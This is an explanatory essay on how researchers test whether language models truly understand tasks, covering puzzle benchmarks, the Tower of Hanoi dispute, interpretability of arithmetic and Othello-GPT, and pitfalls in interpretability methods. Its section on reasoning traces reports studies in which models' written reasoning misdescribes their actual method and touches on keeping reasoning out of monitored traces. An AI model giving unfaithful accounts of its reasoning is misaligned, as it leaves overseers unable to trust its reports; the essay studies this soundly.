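If the model had had an independent 63% chance of solving each grid, it would have solved all ten in about 1% of the puzzles. It actually solved all ten in 23%, which suggests that it had found a reliable rule for a good number of puzzles. In many others, it probably had a rule that worked only sometimes, or had the right rule but trouble applying it. Trouble applying the right rule is likely in some cases, because exact scoring counts a grid with one wrong cell as a failure.

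Faulty puzzles could also produce this pattern. Mondorf and colleagues found inconsistent or ambiguous rules in 6.2% of the puzzles they first generated, and corrected them. They also found that in 69% of the puzzles, at least one model solved each of the ten grids, so most of the puzzles that Qwen3.5-27B failed to complete were probably solvable. They did not test commercial models, the strongest of which may well be more consistent.

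### Valid routes on an impossible map

A model can give consistently right answers and still lack the general picture that those answers suggest. Keyon Vafa and colleagues showed this in 2024 with models that they trained on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. The models had not learned an accurate street map. Yet when given a start and a destination, they almost always produced legal turns and found a valid route, even for pairs of places that they hadn't seen together.

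If two taxis take different streets to the same corner and are heading for the same destination, the same turns are open to both from there. A model that keeps track of its place on a map should therefore allow both taxis the same turns. Vafa and colleagues compared many such pairs and found that the models often treated the two taxis differently. The map they reconstructed from a model's routes contained streets that don't exist, some of which would have had to pass over others.

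The researchers also forced the models to take detours, as a driver has to when a road is closed. The models then produced far fewer valid routes. Someone with a coherent map could find another way from the new position. The models had evidently learned a lot about which turns tend to follow which, and this was enough until a detour took them off the usual routes.

These results are evidence against the models having a coherent map of Manhattan, but they don't show that the models had no map. A network might represent most of the city correctly and still fail many comparisons because it represents the rest badly. It would be interesting to know whether the inconsistencies cluster in particular districts, which would suggest a map with gaps, or occur everywhere, which would suggest something less like a map.

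### When failure misleads

So far, failure on a changed input has counted against an ability. Grzankowski and colleagues call this argument the "robustness strategy" and set it out in three steps:

1. If a model has an ability, it should succeed on every type of task for which the ability is enough.
2. The model fails on one of these tasks.
3. So we should be less confident that it has the ability, because the ability no longer best explains its successes.

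They give the example of a student who does well on his own tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's. The tutor would reasonably suspect he had cheated or memorised questions that the tutor kept reusing. A single failure is much weaker evidence, because something else may explain it equally well. People asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark often answer two, although they know it was Noah's Ark. Nobody infers from this mistake, known as the Moses illusion, that they can't understand questions.

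The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that comparisons between people and machines should separate performance from competence. As Grzankowski and colleagues report, Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf name three things that could make a language model perform below its competence:

- Auxiliary task demands. The test also requires something other than the ability in question. Models have often miscounted the letter r in "strawberry", but a model may receive the word as three tokens, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", and never see the individual letters.
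- Computational limitations. The model may know a method but lack the room or the number of steps to carry it out.
- Mechanistic interference. Another process inside the model gets in the way. The association between "thinks" and being wrong may be an example, if the models can otherwise keep track of beliefs.

Changing the input again can test each of these excuses. If a model counts correctly once the letters of "strawberry" are separated by spaces, the way the word was split into tokens probably caused the error. If it still fails, tokenization is a less likely explanation.

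ConceptARC provides some evidence of auxiliary demands. When Beger and colleagues gave the models pictures instead of digits, o3 wrote the intended rule for 40% of the puzzles but produced the right grid for only 29%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 24% and 6%. Both models often misjudged the size of a grid, an error unrelated to the rule. So accuracy can understate how often a model grasps the intended idea, though it overstated this when the models received digits.

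How hard the answer is to write out also seems to matter. On the counting puzzles, where the answer is often a single row or column, o3 scored 80% with digits and people scored 61%. On the "clean up" puzzles, where the solver has to remove a few stray cells and copy the rest of the grid exactly, o3 scored 47% and people scored 89%. Beger and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty in producing complex grids. That can't be the whole explanation, because in just over half the cases where a model found a rule that fitted the "clean up" examples, the rule wasn't the intended one.

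### The Illusion of Thinking

The best-known dispute about a model's failures concerns *The Illusion of Thinking*, which a team at Apple published in 2025. The team tested reasoning models, which write a long text before answering, on puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg when needed, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. Someone who knows the general method can apply it to any number of disks. The models solved small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to zero, which the team called "complete accuracy collapse".

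If the models had worked by recalling or imitating solutions to small puzzles, a collapse on large ones is what we would expect. Critics objected that the largest puzzles also needed longer answers than the models could write. A tower of n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so the answer roughly doubles in length with every disk. Suppose that each move takes ten tokens, and that a model follows the right method but makes a slip in one move out of a thousand:

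| Disks | Moves | Tokens needed | Chance of no slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 88% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 0.03% |

With a limit of 50,000 tokens, this model couldn't finish the 13-disk puzzle even if it never made a mistake. Without the limit, it would still almost always fail. In both cases its score would collapse between seven and thirteen disks, although it had the method. So we can't tell from a plot of accuracy against the number of disks whether a model lacked the method, reached the token limit or made occasional mistakes.

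The moves themselves are more informative. A model that runs out of room should make correct moves until it stops. One that makes rare slips should go wrong at scattered points, typically after hundreds of correct moves. A model without a general method might go wrong early, or fail on another puzzle that needs only a few moves. Asking for a program that prints the solution would avoid the length limit, but the model could be reciting the program, since the Tower of Hanoi is a textbook exercise. Asking for the next few moves from an unusual position would be a better test, because the answer is short and harder to produce from memory.

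The output limit doesn't explain every failure of this kind. Quanta Magazine mentions further evidence that reasoning models can be unreliable even when they have the right algorithm and enough computation to run it. Tal Linzen, whose laboratory published results similar to Apple's, wants a system to "apply an algorithm reliably", whether or not we call that reasoning. By that standard, frequent errors are a defect even in a model that has the right algorithm.

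Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta that the Apple results were "wrong". He blamed a quirk in the training of models that are now obsolete, and said models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem, though he added that it would be interesting to revisit the experiments. He may be right, since newer models have improved greatly on other tests of long reasoning. But the article includes no test results to support his claim, and he works for the company that sells the models.

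A retest at the same sizes would show whether newer models get past the size at which older ones collapsed, but not why. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, thinks the Apple team found the limit on how many steps a model's training allows it to follow. In his view, newer models have raised this limit unevenly and mostly without learning the underlying algorithm. So he would also expect them to solve puzzles that older models couldn't.

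The two explanations lead to predictions that differ more on larger puzzles. If Kambhampati is right, a newer model's accuracy should collapse again at some greater size, even if the model has enough room to write its answer and rarely slips on smaller puzzles. If the quirk was the only problem, accuracy should fall no faster than the model's error rate on smaller puzzles would imply. A retest would therefore need to use puzzles well beyond the original sizes and report the moves, the scores and each model's output limit.

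### The rivals that remain

A changed input can be evidence against a mechanism only if someone has worked out what that mechanism would do with it. HANS can rule out the shortcuts its makers had in mind, but a model that passes may be using another they didn't think of.

An experiment by Mondorf and colleagues suggests that a few examples can fit many different rules. They trained a small network called VARC from scratch on three examples of each of their 1,600 puzzles. It got 18% of the test grids right and solved all ten grids in 2% of the puzzles. With 24 examples of each puzzle, these figures rose to 77% and 58%, probably because many partial rules fit three examples but few fit 24.

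Any finite set of examples fits more than one rule. "Give the middle colour" and "give the middle colour unless the strip has more than fifty cells" give the same answer for every strip of up to fifty cells. We would normally ignore the second rule because it is contrived. With a neural network, it is harder to know which rules to ignore, since training may lead it to rules that no person would consider. Claude's rule about the second-smallest of the least frequent values is almost as contrived as the fifty-cell rule.

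Von Osten had a similar difficulty. He considered how his questions reached the horse and tested his theory about sound, but he didn't suspect that a movement of his own head was cueing Hans. Pfungst found the movement by watching von Osten closely while Hans tapped, and then showed that he could control the horse with it. Kouwenhoven and colleagues took a comparable step with the word "thinks". After finding that it affected the models' answers, they looked for a corresponding pattern in the activations, altered it, and concluded that the pattern was causing those answers.

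## What has been found inside models that succeed

Researchers have come closest to fully explaining a success in very small networks that do one task. The task they have studied most is modular addition. In addition modulo 113, the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum of two numbers by 113. There are only 12,769 pairs to test, and a network could get them right by memorizing the answers or by using one of several different methods.

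### Adding on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, reverse-engineered the network that Beckmann and Queloz use as their example of principled understanding. It is a transformer, like almost all language models, but it has only one layer. The researchers trained it on 30% of the pairs and tested it on the rest.

Its method is easiest to follow on an ordinary clock, which adds modulo 12. Put the numbers 0 to 11 around a circle, 30° apart. Then 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. Together they make 390°, a full turn plus 30°, which is where 1 is. A network has no dial to turn, so it works with two coordinates for each number, the cosine and sine of its angle:

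1. Look up the coordinates. For 10 they are (0.5, −0.87), and for 3 they are (0, 1).
2. Combine them. The cosine of the total angle is cos x cos y − sin x sin y, or 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87. The sine is sin x cos y + cos x sin y, or (−0.87) × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The point (0.87, 0.5) is at 30°.
3. Score each possible answer c by cos(30° × (10 + 3 − c)). The answer 1 scores 1, its neighbours 0 and 2 score 0.87, and 7, on the far side of the circle, scores −1. The highest score wins.

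With all 113 numbers in order on one circle, the right answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998, so a little noise could change which number scores highest. The network therefore uses five circles, each with the numbers in a different order. Adding 1 moves you 14/113 of a turn on the first circle, and 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 and 52/113 on the others. The right answer scores 1 on every circle, for a total of 5. An answer that is one too high scores fairly well on the first circle but badly on the rest, for a total of about −2 if all five count equally.

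Nanda and colleagues tested this account by changing the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies made its predictions much worse, while removing everything except the five made them slightly better. They also replaced 433 of the network's 512 hidden units with formulas built from sines and cosines, without changing its accuracy. These results are far stronger evidence for the account than a perfect score, because the account predicted which parts of the network could be removed without harming its performance.

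The network switched from memorised sums to a general method more gradually than its scores improved. The circles formed between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the examples, while the network's answers to new sums stayed poor. Accuracy on new sums jumped only afterwards, as training removed the memorised answers. Someone who looked only at the scores during that period would have wrongly concluded that the network had merely memorised its examples, when it already contained much of a general method.

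The jump depended on weight decay, a training rule that keeps shrinking the weights. The circles need smaller weights than memorised sums do, so weight decay favours them. Without it, or some similar pressure, these networks never reached the general method. The method also appears elsewhere. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) describes periodic features and the same trigonometric identities in an image-generating network that adds numbers shown as pictures.

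### Clocks and pizzas

This method suits the task well, but not every successful network uses it. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained many small networks to add modulo 59 and varied how much each could use attention, the operation that sets how strongly each token draws on the others. Networks with ordinary attention seemed to use the method above, which the researchers call the clock. Networks with fixed attention used another, which they call the pizza. Both methods gave perfect accuracy.

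The pizza method starts from the same circle but averages the two points instead of adding their angles. On the 12-hour clock, the midpoint between 10 and 3 lies at 15°. Doubling that gives 30°, the position of 1. The midpoint between 6 and 7, which also add up to 1, lies at 195°, and doubling that gives 390°, which is the same position. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to identify which thin pizza slice of the circle contains the midpoint.

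This method can't distinguish between pairs of opposite numbers. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the circle, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. Nearly opposite pairs give a weak signal. The midpoint of 10 and 3 is only about a quarter of the way from the centre to the edge, while the midpoint of 6 and 7 is almost at the edge. The networks make up for this by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one may be close together on another.

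Zhong and colleagues exposed the weakness by removing circles. With three circles left, a pizza network got 91.4% of sums right, while a clock network got them all right. With one circle left, the pizza network got 32.8% right, and its accuracy fell to zero for pairs of numbers a certain distance apart. Distance made no difference to the clock network's accuracy. Testing the intact networks' accuracy could not have revealed this, because both got every sum right.

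We know most about the networks that arrange their numbers in clean circles, but these are a minority of the networks that can do this task. Only about a third of the one-layer networks had clean circles, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. The others used lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later work.

Two later papers dispute that clocks and pizzas are different algorithms. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) downloaded the networks Zhong's team had trained, grouped the hidden units by frequency, and studied each group as a whole. The supposed clock network had the same flat disc of midpoints as the pizza network, with over 99% of the variation in two dimensions. They conclude that the clock "does not occur naturally in practice".

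*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) had already argued that all these networks follow one general plan. Each frequency narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and the sets overlap only at the right one. The Chinese remainder theorem works in a similar way. For example, the only non-negative number below 91 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13 is 10. The networks' sets are approximate, and the number of frequencies they need grows only with the logarithm of the modulus.

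Part of this dispute is about how finely to describe an algorithm. Two networks can follow the same general plan but carry it out differently, and Zhong's two networks behaved differently once they had lost most of their circles. But whether a network multiplies coordinates, as in step 2 above, or averages points is a question of fact, and the newer analysis is evidence against multiplication. If that analysis is right, step 2 is probably also wrong for Nanda's network, which has the same kind of attention. The description of the five frequencies and the scoring of answers would still hold. On any of these accounts, the network uses the values of both numbers to find a sum it has never seen, so its mechanism is task-relevant.

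### Addition in language models

A language model learns arithmetic as a by-product of predicting text, so there is less reason to expect a single neat method. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, looked for one in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two versions of Llama 3, with 8 and 70 billion weights. They gave a model a prompt such as "226 − 68 =", replaced some of its activations with those from another, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how far the answer shifted. In the smaller Llama model, they found a circuit that reproduced 96% of the model's performance on problems the model could solve. In the later layers, the circuit needed only about 200 units per layer, or 1.5% of each layer's units.

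Most of these units followed simple rules. One was active for subtractions whose result lay between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Others responded when, for example, a number was even or fell within a certain range. No single rule picks out 158, but the small effects of many rules can combine to select it. The researchers matched 91% of the most important units to at least one such rule, and they call the whole collection a "bag of heuristics".

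To check that the rules mattered, Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the units for one rule at a time. Accuracy fell from about 95% by an average of 29 points on problems to which the rule applied, and by less on other problems. Many answers stayed correct because other rules also contributed to them. Accuracy dropped much further when the researchers switched off units from several rules that applied to the same problem. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 units per layer in this way left accuracy close to zero.

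When the model got a problem wrong, the units that applied to it seemed to give the right answer less total support than they did on problems it got right. The model didn't seem to lack rules for those problems, since wrong answers in the sample that the researchers checked came with slightly more applicable units than right ones. The researchers also found no sign that the rules had replaced some earlier method. In Pythia-6.9B, whose developers published snapshots from its training, the rules built up gradually and already accounted for most of the model's arithmetic in the earliest snapshot that could do any.

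In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98%. In all three, the activations for a number followed a shape the researchers call a helix, which combines a position on a line with positions on circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100.

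In the earlier example of 36 + 59, 36 is in the same place as 6 on the circle of ten, at 216°, and 59 is in the same place as 9, at 324°. These angles add up to 540°, or one and a half turns, which is the place of 5. On the circle of a hundred, the angles are 129.6° and 212.4°, and their total of 342° is the place of 95. Because the first circle fixes the last digit, the second could be off by as much as 14° and still identify the answer as 95, not 85 or 105.

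To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave it an addition problem with the wrong first number, then replaced that number's activations with ones calculated from the helix formula for the right number. This raised the right answer's score (the raw number that the program converts into a probability) by up to 7.2. Using the model's real activations for the right number raised it by 8.3, and using a polynomial formula with the same number of terms raised it by only 3.1. A helix fitted to the numbers in a shuffled order had no such effect. By the end of the prompt, the activations also fitted a helix for the sum. From this and further patching, they infer that GPT-J brings the two numbers together at the equals sign, builds the helix for their sum in layers 14 to 18, and uses that helix to produce the answer in layers 19 to 27.

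Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and their account has features of both. They found two paths through the model that joined only near the end. One worked with rough values, something near 36 plus something near 60, and led to a sum of about 92. The other contained activity specific to adding a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9, and led to an answer ending in 5. When the researchers replaced the activity for "6 and 9" with that for "9 and 9", the last digit shifted by the expected amount. The same activity also appeared in quite different text, such as when the model had to work out the year of a journal volume.

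### Do the findings conflict?

The two studies of smaller models both cover GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, but they looked at different things. Kantamneni and Tegmark mainly describe how the models represent numbers, while Nikankin and colleagues describe what single units do with them. The studies would contradict each other if one showed that these models have a general algorithm and the other showed that they don't. But a unit that is active whenever a sum ends in 5 can be both a heuristic, as Nikankin and colleagues describe it, and one of the parts that read the circle of ten in Kantamneni and Tegmark's description.

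If a model rotates one number by the other, moving the first number around its circle should move the answer by the matching amount, whatever the second number is. If it relies on separate rules, damaging some of its units should cause errors in some sums but not others. Each study found roughly what its own account predicts, so the disagreement remains. However, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran their patching experiments only on sums that the model got right. GPT-J got almost a fifth of all the sums wrong, and an exact rotation would not make those errors. Most likely, these models represent numbers in a general way and combine them using many units, each reliable over part of the range. Haiku's activity for "6 and 9" looks like one entry in a table of a hundred such pairs.

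The form of the input may also affect how a model adds. Nikankin and colleagues point out that these models receive a number such as 226 as a single token, so the input lacks the separate digits that column addition needs. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) cites work on small transformers that add longer numbers by splitting the task into a parallel stream for each digit, with different methods for different positions. A language model that reads one digit at a time might do something closer to this.

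### A board that nobody showed the model

The same question arises outside arithmetic, in the board game Othello. Two players place discs on a board of 64 squares, and a move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from about 20 million randomly generated games. The lists contained only the names of squares, without the rules or a picture of the board. The model's top choice for the next move was illegal about once in 10,000 times. The researchers also picked one of the four possible first moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data. The model trained on the remaining games did almost as well, so it can't have been repeating whole games from memory.

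A single early move can change the colour of discs all over the board, so a model that kept track of the position would have a great advantage. Li's team trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Simple probes did badly, but slightly more complex ones were wrong less than 2% of the time. Neel Nanda and others later showed that simple probes also work if they are trained to identify whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. The activations therefore held the position in a simple form, which the earlier simple probes missed because they were trained to identify colours.

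Li's team then changed the model's activations as if one disc had changed colour, and checked its list of likely moves against the altered board. The list contained on average between two and three errors per position before the change, and about one error in every ten positions afterwards. This is why people cite Othello-GPT as a model that learned a representation of the world from text alone.

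But a model could produce a record of the board in many ways. A person would look along each line from the new disc and turn over the discs it traps. According to Nikankin and colleagues, a 2024 analysis found that Othello-GPT instead predicts legal moves with many heuristics. One of these might cover only a few neighbouring squares, such as a rule that a newly played disc has captured the disc next to it if the square beyond already holds one of the player's own. The model does have a record of the board, since changing that record changes the moves it predicts, but it seems to build the record piece by piece.

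That resembles the arithmetic results, except that a large enough set of local rules could cover every position in Othello, which has 64 squares and a limited number of lines, while no finite set of rules about particular ranges and endings covers all sums. Beckmann and Queloz stress that general mechanisms and rules of thumb often exist side by side in one model, so finding one doesn't rule out the other.

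### What the model writes about its own reasoning

Anthropic's researchers also asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59. It described column addition, including carrying the 1, but they had found no carrying in the activity they traced. Presumably the model learned to explain addition from people's explanations and separately learned to add by whatever method reduced its errors.

This explanation came after the answer, so it couldn't have helped to produce it. A reasoning trace is different. The program feeds each token of the trace back into the model, so the text can influence the answer that follows. Whether it does is something researchers can test by changing the trace, and Quanta Magazine reports several such experiments:

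- Subbarao Kambhampati's group replaced correct traces with incorrect or irrelevant ones, and a model's performance on a formal reasoning task didn't get worse. When they trained a model only on correct traces, it still sometimes wrote an invalid trace and then gave the right solution.
- Researchers at New York University found that strings of dots could work in place of readable reasoning.
- A team from Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, found that between 30% and 60% of the steps written by openly available reasoning models had "minimal causal impact" on answers to mathematics questions. Cutting half of the steps barely lowered the models' scores.

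These results are good evidence that a trace can read like a derivation without being one, but they don't show that traces have no effect on the answer. Even dots give the model extra computation before it answers, and the models that used them had been specially trained to. Ordinary models, which lack that training, may depend on the words. In the third experiment, between 40% and 70% of the steps had more than a minimal effect. Deletion can also make a useful step look useless. If someone works out a sum twice to check it, crossing out either copy alone won't change the answer, but crossing out both might.

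There is also evidence that models depend more on their reasoning traces when tasks are harder. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic cut a model's reasoning short and made it answer at once. This changed the answer more than 60% of the time on a set of algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on easy school science questions. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that models struggle to keep their reasoning out of the trace when a task is too difficult to do without writing anything down.

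A simple reason is that a model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much it can compute before producing the next token. It can add 36 and 59 within that limit, but for a calculation with hundreds of dependent steps it has to store intermediate results somewhere, most obviously in the text. The experiments may therefore conflict mostly because they tested different tasks. A trace is likely to matter when the model couldn't have answered without it, but may not affect the answer otherwise.

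Even a reasoning trace that helps a model reach its answer may misdescribe the method. The model might use the line "carry the 1" to store a digit it found another way. Pavel Izmailov, who works at New York University and Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that he doubts reinforcement learning gives models any incentive to write faithful traces. Kambhampati goes further and compares the traces to someone mumbling to jog their memory, where the words matter only if they help the person remember.

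Outside researchers can't easily settle this for the strongest commercial models, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish the raw traces. In 2026, one of OpenAI's models solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics. OpenAI then released a summary of the reasoning that two experts had rewritten with the help of another model. Researchers can't use a summary to test whether deleting a step from the reasoning would change the proof.

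### Where each method would fail

The methods in these cases differ in how general they are, so we should expect mistakes on different inputs. Some of the failures in the last column are predictions that researchers haven't tested.

| Model | How it succeeds | Where it should fail |
|---|---|---|
| Nanda's network, modulo 113 | One general procedure, repeated on five circles | Any other modulus, but no pair within its range |
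| Pizza networks, modulo 59 | One procedure with weak spots that several circles cover | Pairs that are nearly opposite on most of the circles, if it loses some |
| GPT-J, Pythia and Llama 3 | A general layout of numbers, combined by many partial rules | Sums where the rules push weakly, and probably numbers that take several tokens |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku on 36 + 59 | Two partial paths, for size and last digit | Sums where the size estimate is off by more than about five |
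| Othello-GPT | A record of the board, kept up to date by many local rules | Positions where several rules misfire, and any larger board |

The kind of mistake Haiku makes would help show how it adds. If the last-digit path works and the size estimate is too high or too low, the answer should be wrong by exactly ten. For 36 + 59, an answer of 105 would point to a bad estimate, since forgetting a carry never makes a sum too large. An answer of 85 would be less informative, because forgetting to carry in column addition also gives 85.

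GPT-J's method of addition may fail for three-digit numbers, even those that are single tokens. The model has single tokens for numbers up to 361, but Kantamneni and Tegmark found a sharp break in its activations at 100, which suggests that it represents three-digit numbers differently. They tested addition only up to 99 + 99, so it is an open question whether the same rotation works for 136 + 159.

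Some successes come from recalling a stored fact rather than working out the answer, as when GPT-2 completes "iPhone was developed by" with "Apple." In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) took 10,000 facts that the model could complete correctly and put a false version in front of each one, such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google." The model then favoured the false answer in 96% of cases, because a mechanism that copies from the prompt outweighed the one that recalls the fact. "Redefine" is arguably an instruction to do this, so the false answer isn't clearly a mistake. But the result shows that this kind of success is fragile when the prompt contradicts the stored fact. The fact is still in the weights, and Ortu and colleagues could considerably strengthen its influence on the answer by raising a few attention values.

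## How interpretability findings can themselves be lucky

A proposed mechanism can fit the evidence and still be wrong. The clock account of modular addition passed several tests in 2023, but two years later other researchers examined the same networks and found that they averaged points where the account required multiplication. We can therefore ask whether an explanation, like an answer, is right by more than luck. Suppose a researcher finds a circuit that reproduces a model's answers on a few hundred prompts and describes what the circuit does. The description may be true, but the researcher may have tried so many circuits that one was likely to fit, or used a method that finds patterns in anything. Several different mechanisms may also fit those prompts equally well.

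### The dead salmon

Chance findings were a problem in brain imaging before they were one in interpretability. In 2009, Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found points in the salmon that seemed to respond to the photographs. A scan measures thousands of points, and the analysis tested each one separately. With 10,000 points and a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand, about ten will look active by chance. The apparent activity disappeared once the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

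Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that research on neural networks needs a similar correction. Their equivalent of the dead salmon is a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. They ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a randomized version of BERT, an early language model. A probe trained on its activations could still tell positive from negative sentences better than chance. They also cite studies in which other methods gave plausible results on random networks, including sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features that people can label.

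Unlike the salmon result, the probe's success isn't due to chance, so correcting for the number of tests wouldn't remove it. A random network scrambles its input without destroying the information in it. A sentence containing "awful" therefore still produces different activations from one containing "excellent", and the probe can learn the difference. The right check is to compare the results from a trained network with what the same method finds in a random one.

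Méloux and colleagues turn that comparison into a test. The researcher scores the explanation on the trained network, then applies the same method to B copies with randomised weights:

p = (1 + number of randomised copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

The test compared trained models with randomised copies on three probing tasks, using 20 copies for each task. For sentiment, every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but the test couldn't distinguish any layer from the randomised copies. For parts of speech, it could distinguish only the middle layers. The third task was to read the latitude and longitude of named places from Pythia-160m, a small model. Its final layers beat layers with random weights, although some of the geography was already present in the word vectors before the first layer.

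The sentiment result is weaker than it looks because the test used only 20 randomised copies, so p can't fall below 1/21 (about 0.048). If one copy matches the trained network, p rises to 2/21 (about 0.095), and the layer fails at the usual 0.05 threshold. The trained network's advantage also grew in the later layers, so a test with a few hundred copies might well have given a different answer. In any case, Méloux and colleagues call beating a random network a "very low bar".

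### Probes that learn the task themselves

John Hewitt and Percy Liang studied this problem in 2019, using probes trained to predict parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. An accurate probe might be reading the part of speech from the activations, or it might be using them only to identify the word, having learned from its own training examples that "dog" is usually a noun.

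To measure the second possibility, Hewitt and Liang invented control tasks. They gave every word a tag at random and kept it the same wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always be a 12 and "run" always a 3. ELMo can't have learned these tags, because they didn't exist when it was trained. A probe can only get them right by memorising them. The measure that matters is then the gap between the two tasks:

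selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Probes with a hidden layer did very well on both the part-of-speech task and the control task, so their accuracy on parts of speech was poor evidence about ELMo. Linear probes did almost as well on parts of speech and much worse on the control. The choice of measure also affected which layer of ELMo seemed to represent grammar best. Probes on the first layer were slightly more accurate, but probes on the second were much more selective.

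A high control score shows only that a complex probe could have memorised the real tags, and we can't determine from its accuracy whether it did. Researchers have since limited the capacity of their probes, or followed probing with ablation because even a selective probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe finds.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

Interventions can fail to single out one explanation of how a network works, although researchers hoped they would settle what probes could not. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), an earlier paper led by Méloux, tested this in networks small enough for every possible circuit to be examined. The networks computed simple logical functions such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. A single network contained many circuits that reproduced its outputs perfectly, and one circuit often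 had several interpretations. When the researchers instead started with candidate algorithms and looked for each one in the network, several fitted.

It is easy to see how this could happen with XOR, because there are at least two ways to compute it:

- Check that A or B is true, and that A and B aren't both true.
- Check whether A is true without B, or B is true without A.

Suppose a network has units for all four of these conditions, and either pair is enough to produce the output. One researcher reports a circuit made of the first pair, and another reports the second. Both circuits give the right output for every input. If someone switches off the first pair to test whether the network needs it, the output stays the same because the second pair compensates. Tom McGrath and colleagues found the same kind of compensation in language models in 2023 and called it the hydra effect.

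Méloux and colleagues describe this as a failure of identifiability. A question is identifiable if the evidence we could collect would single out one answer. They want researchers to decide beforehand which questions an explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation they will consider and how they will measure mistakes. The average error of an explanation e is then:

L(e) = E_{q∼μ}[D(q(C), S_e(q))]

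Here q is a question about the network C, such as what it would output with a certain unit switched off, and μ sets how often each question comes up. D measures the distance between the true answer, q(C), and the explanation's answer, S_e(q). The task is identifiable if only one explanation has the lowest error.

In the XOR example, both circuits have zero error if we ask only about the intact network's outputs. If we also ask what happens when each pair is switched off, both have some error, since each implies that losing its own pair would ruin the output. Only an explanation that includes both pairs, with either one sufficient, predicts every result correctly. Better questions can therefore sometimes distinguish between explanations that had fit equally well. Where they can't, Méloux and colleagues want researchers to report the uncertainty, much as they would report a confidence interval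 in a clinical trial. They describe the framework as tentative and haven't yet used it to explain a large model.

One reply is that we don't always need a unique explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* itself suggests that an explanation may be good enough if it helps us predict and control the network. Another reply is to describe the network more coarsely, as McCracken and colleagues did when they argued that clocks and pizzas follow one general plan. This can work, but the description that fits both XOR circuits, "the network answers yes when its inputs differ", only repeats what the network computes.

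### Mappings that fit any network

A third problem affects causal abstraction, in which researchers write down an algorithm and look for it inside a network. They map each variable in the algorithm to activations in the network. To test the map, they copy the activations for one variable from one prompt into another and check whether the output changes as the algorithm implies. The share of swaps that pass this test is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

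Most researchers use linear maps, in which each variable corresponds to certain directions in the space of activations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linearity. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Denis Sutter and colleagues proved that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, a map of unlimited complexity can match any network to any algorithm. They also tested language models with random weights on the kind of sentence about John and Mary that GPT-2 Small can complete. These models can't do the task, but a flexible map from their activations to the algorithm still reached 100% accuracy.

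In that experiment, the map, rather than the network, solved the task. A random network preserves enough of the prompt for a powerful map to recover the names and then select whatever activations produce the required output.

Researchers could allow only simple maps, but Sutter and colleagues argue that the result would then depend on an assumption about how networks store information, and that we have no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. A strict limit can also hide something real. Researchers using simple probes on Othello-GPT didn't find the board until they looked for "mine" and "theirs" instead of black and white. Still, when a simple map and a complex one both fit, it seems reasonable to trust the simple one more, for the same reason that Hewitt and Liang trusted the linear probe.

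### What each kind of evidence supports

Some lucky findings are really modest findings that researchers describe too strongly. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort claims about networks using a ladder of causal evidence that the computer scientist Judea Pearl devised. Their main example is a chatbot's refusal of harmful requests:

| Evidence | Question | What a positive result supports | What it doesn't support |
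|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Do certain activations go with refusals? | We can read refusal from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | The change affects refusals under the conditions tested | This is the only refusal mechanism, or it will work on new jailbreaks |
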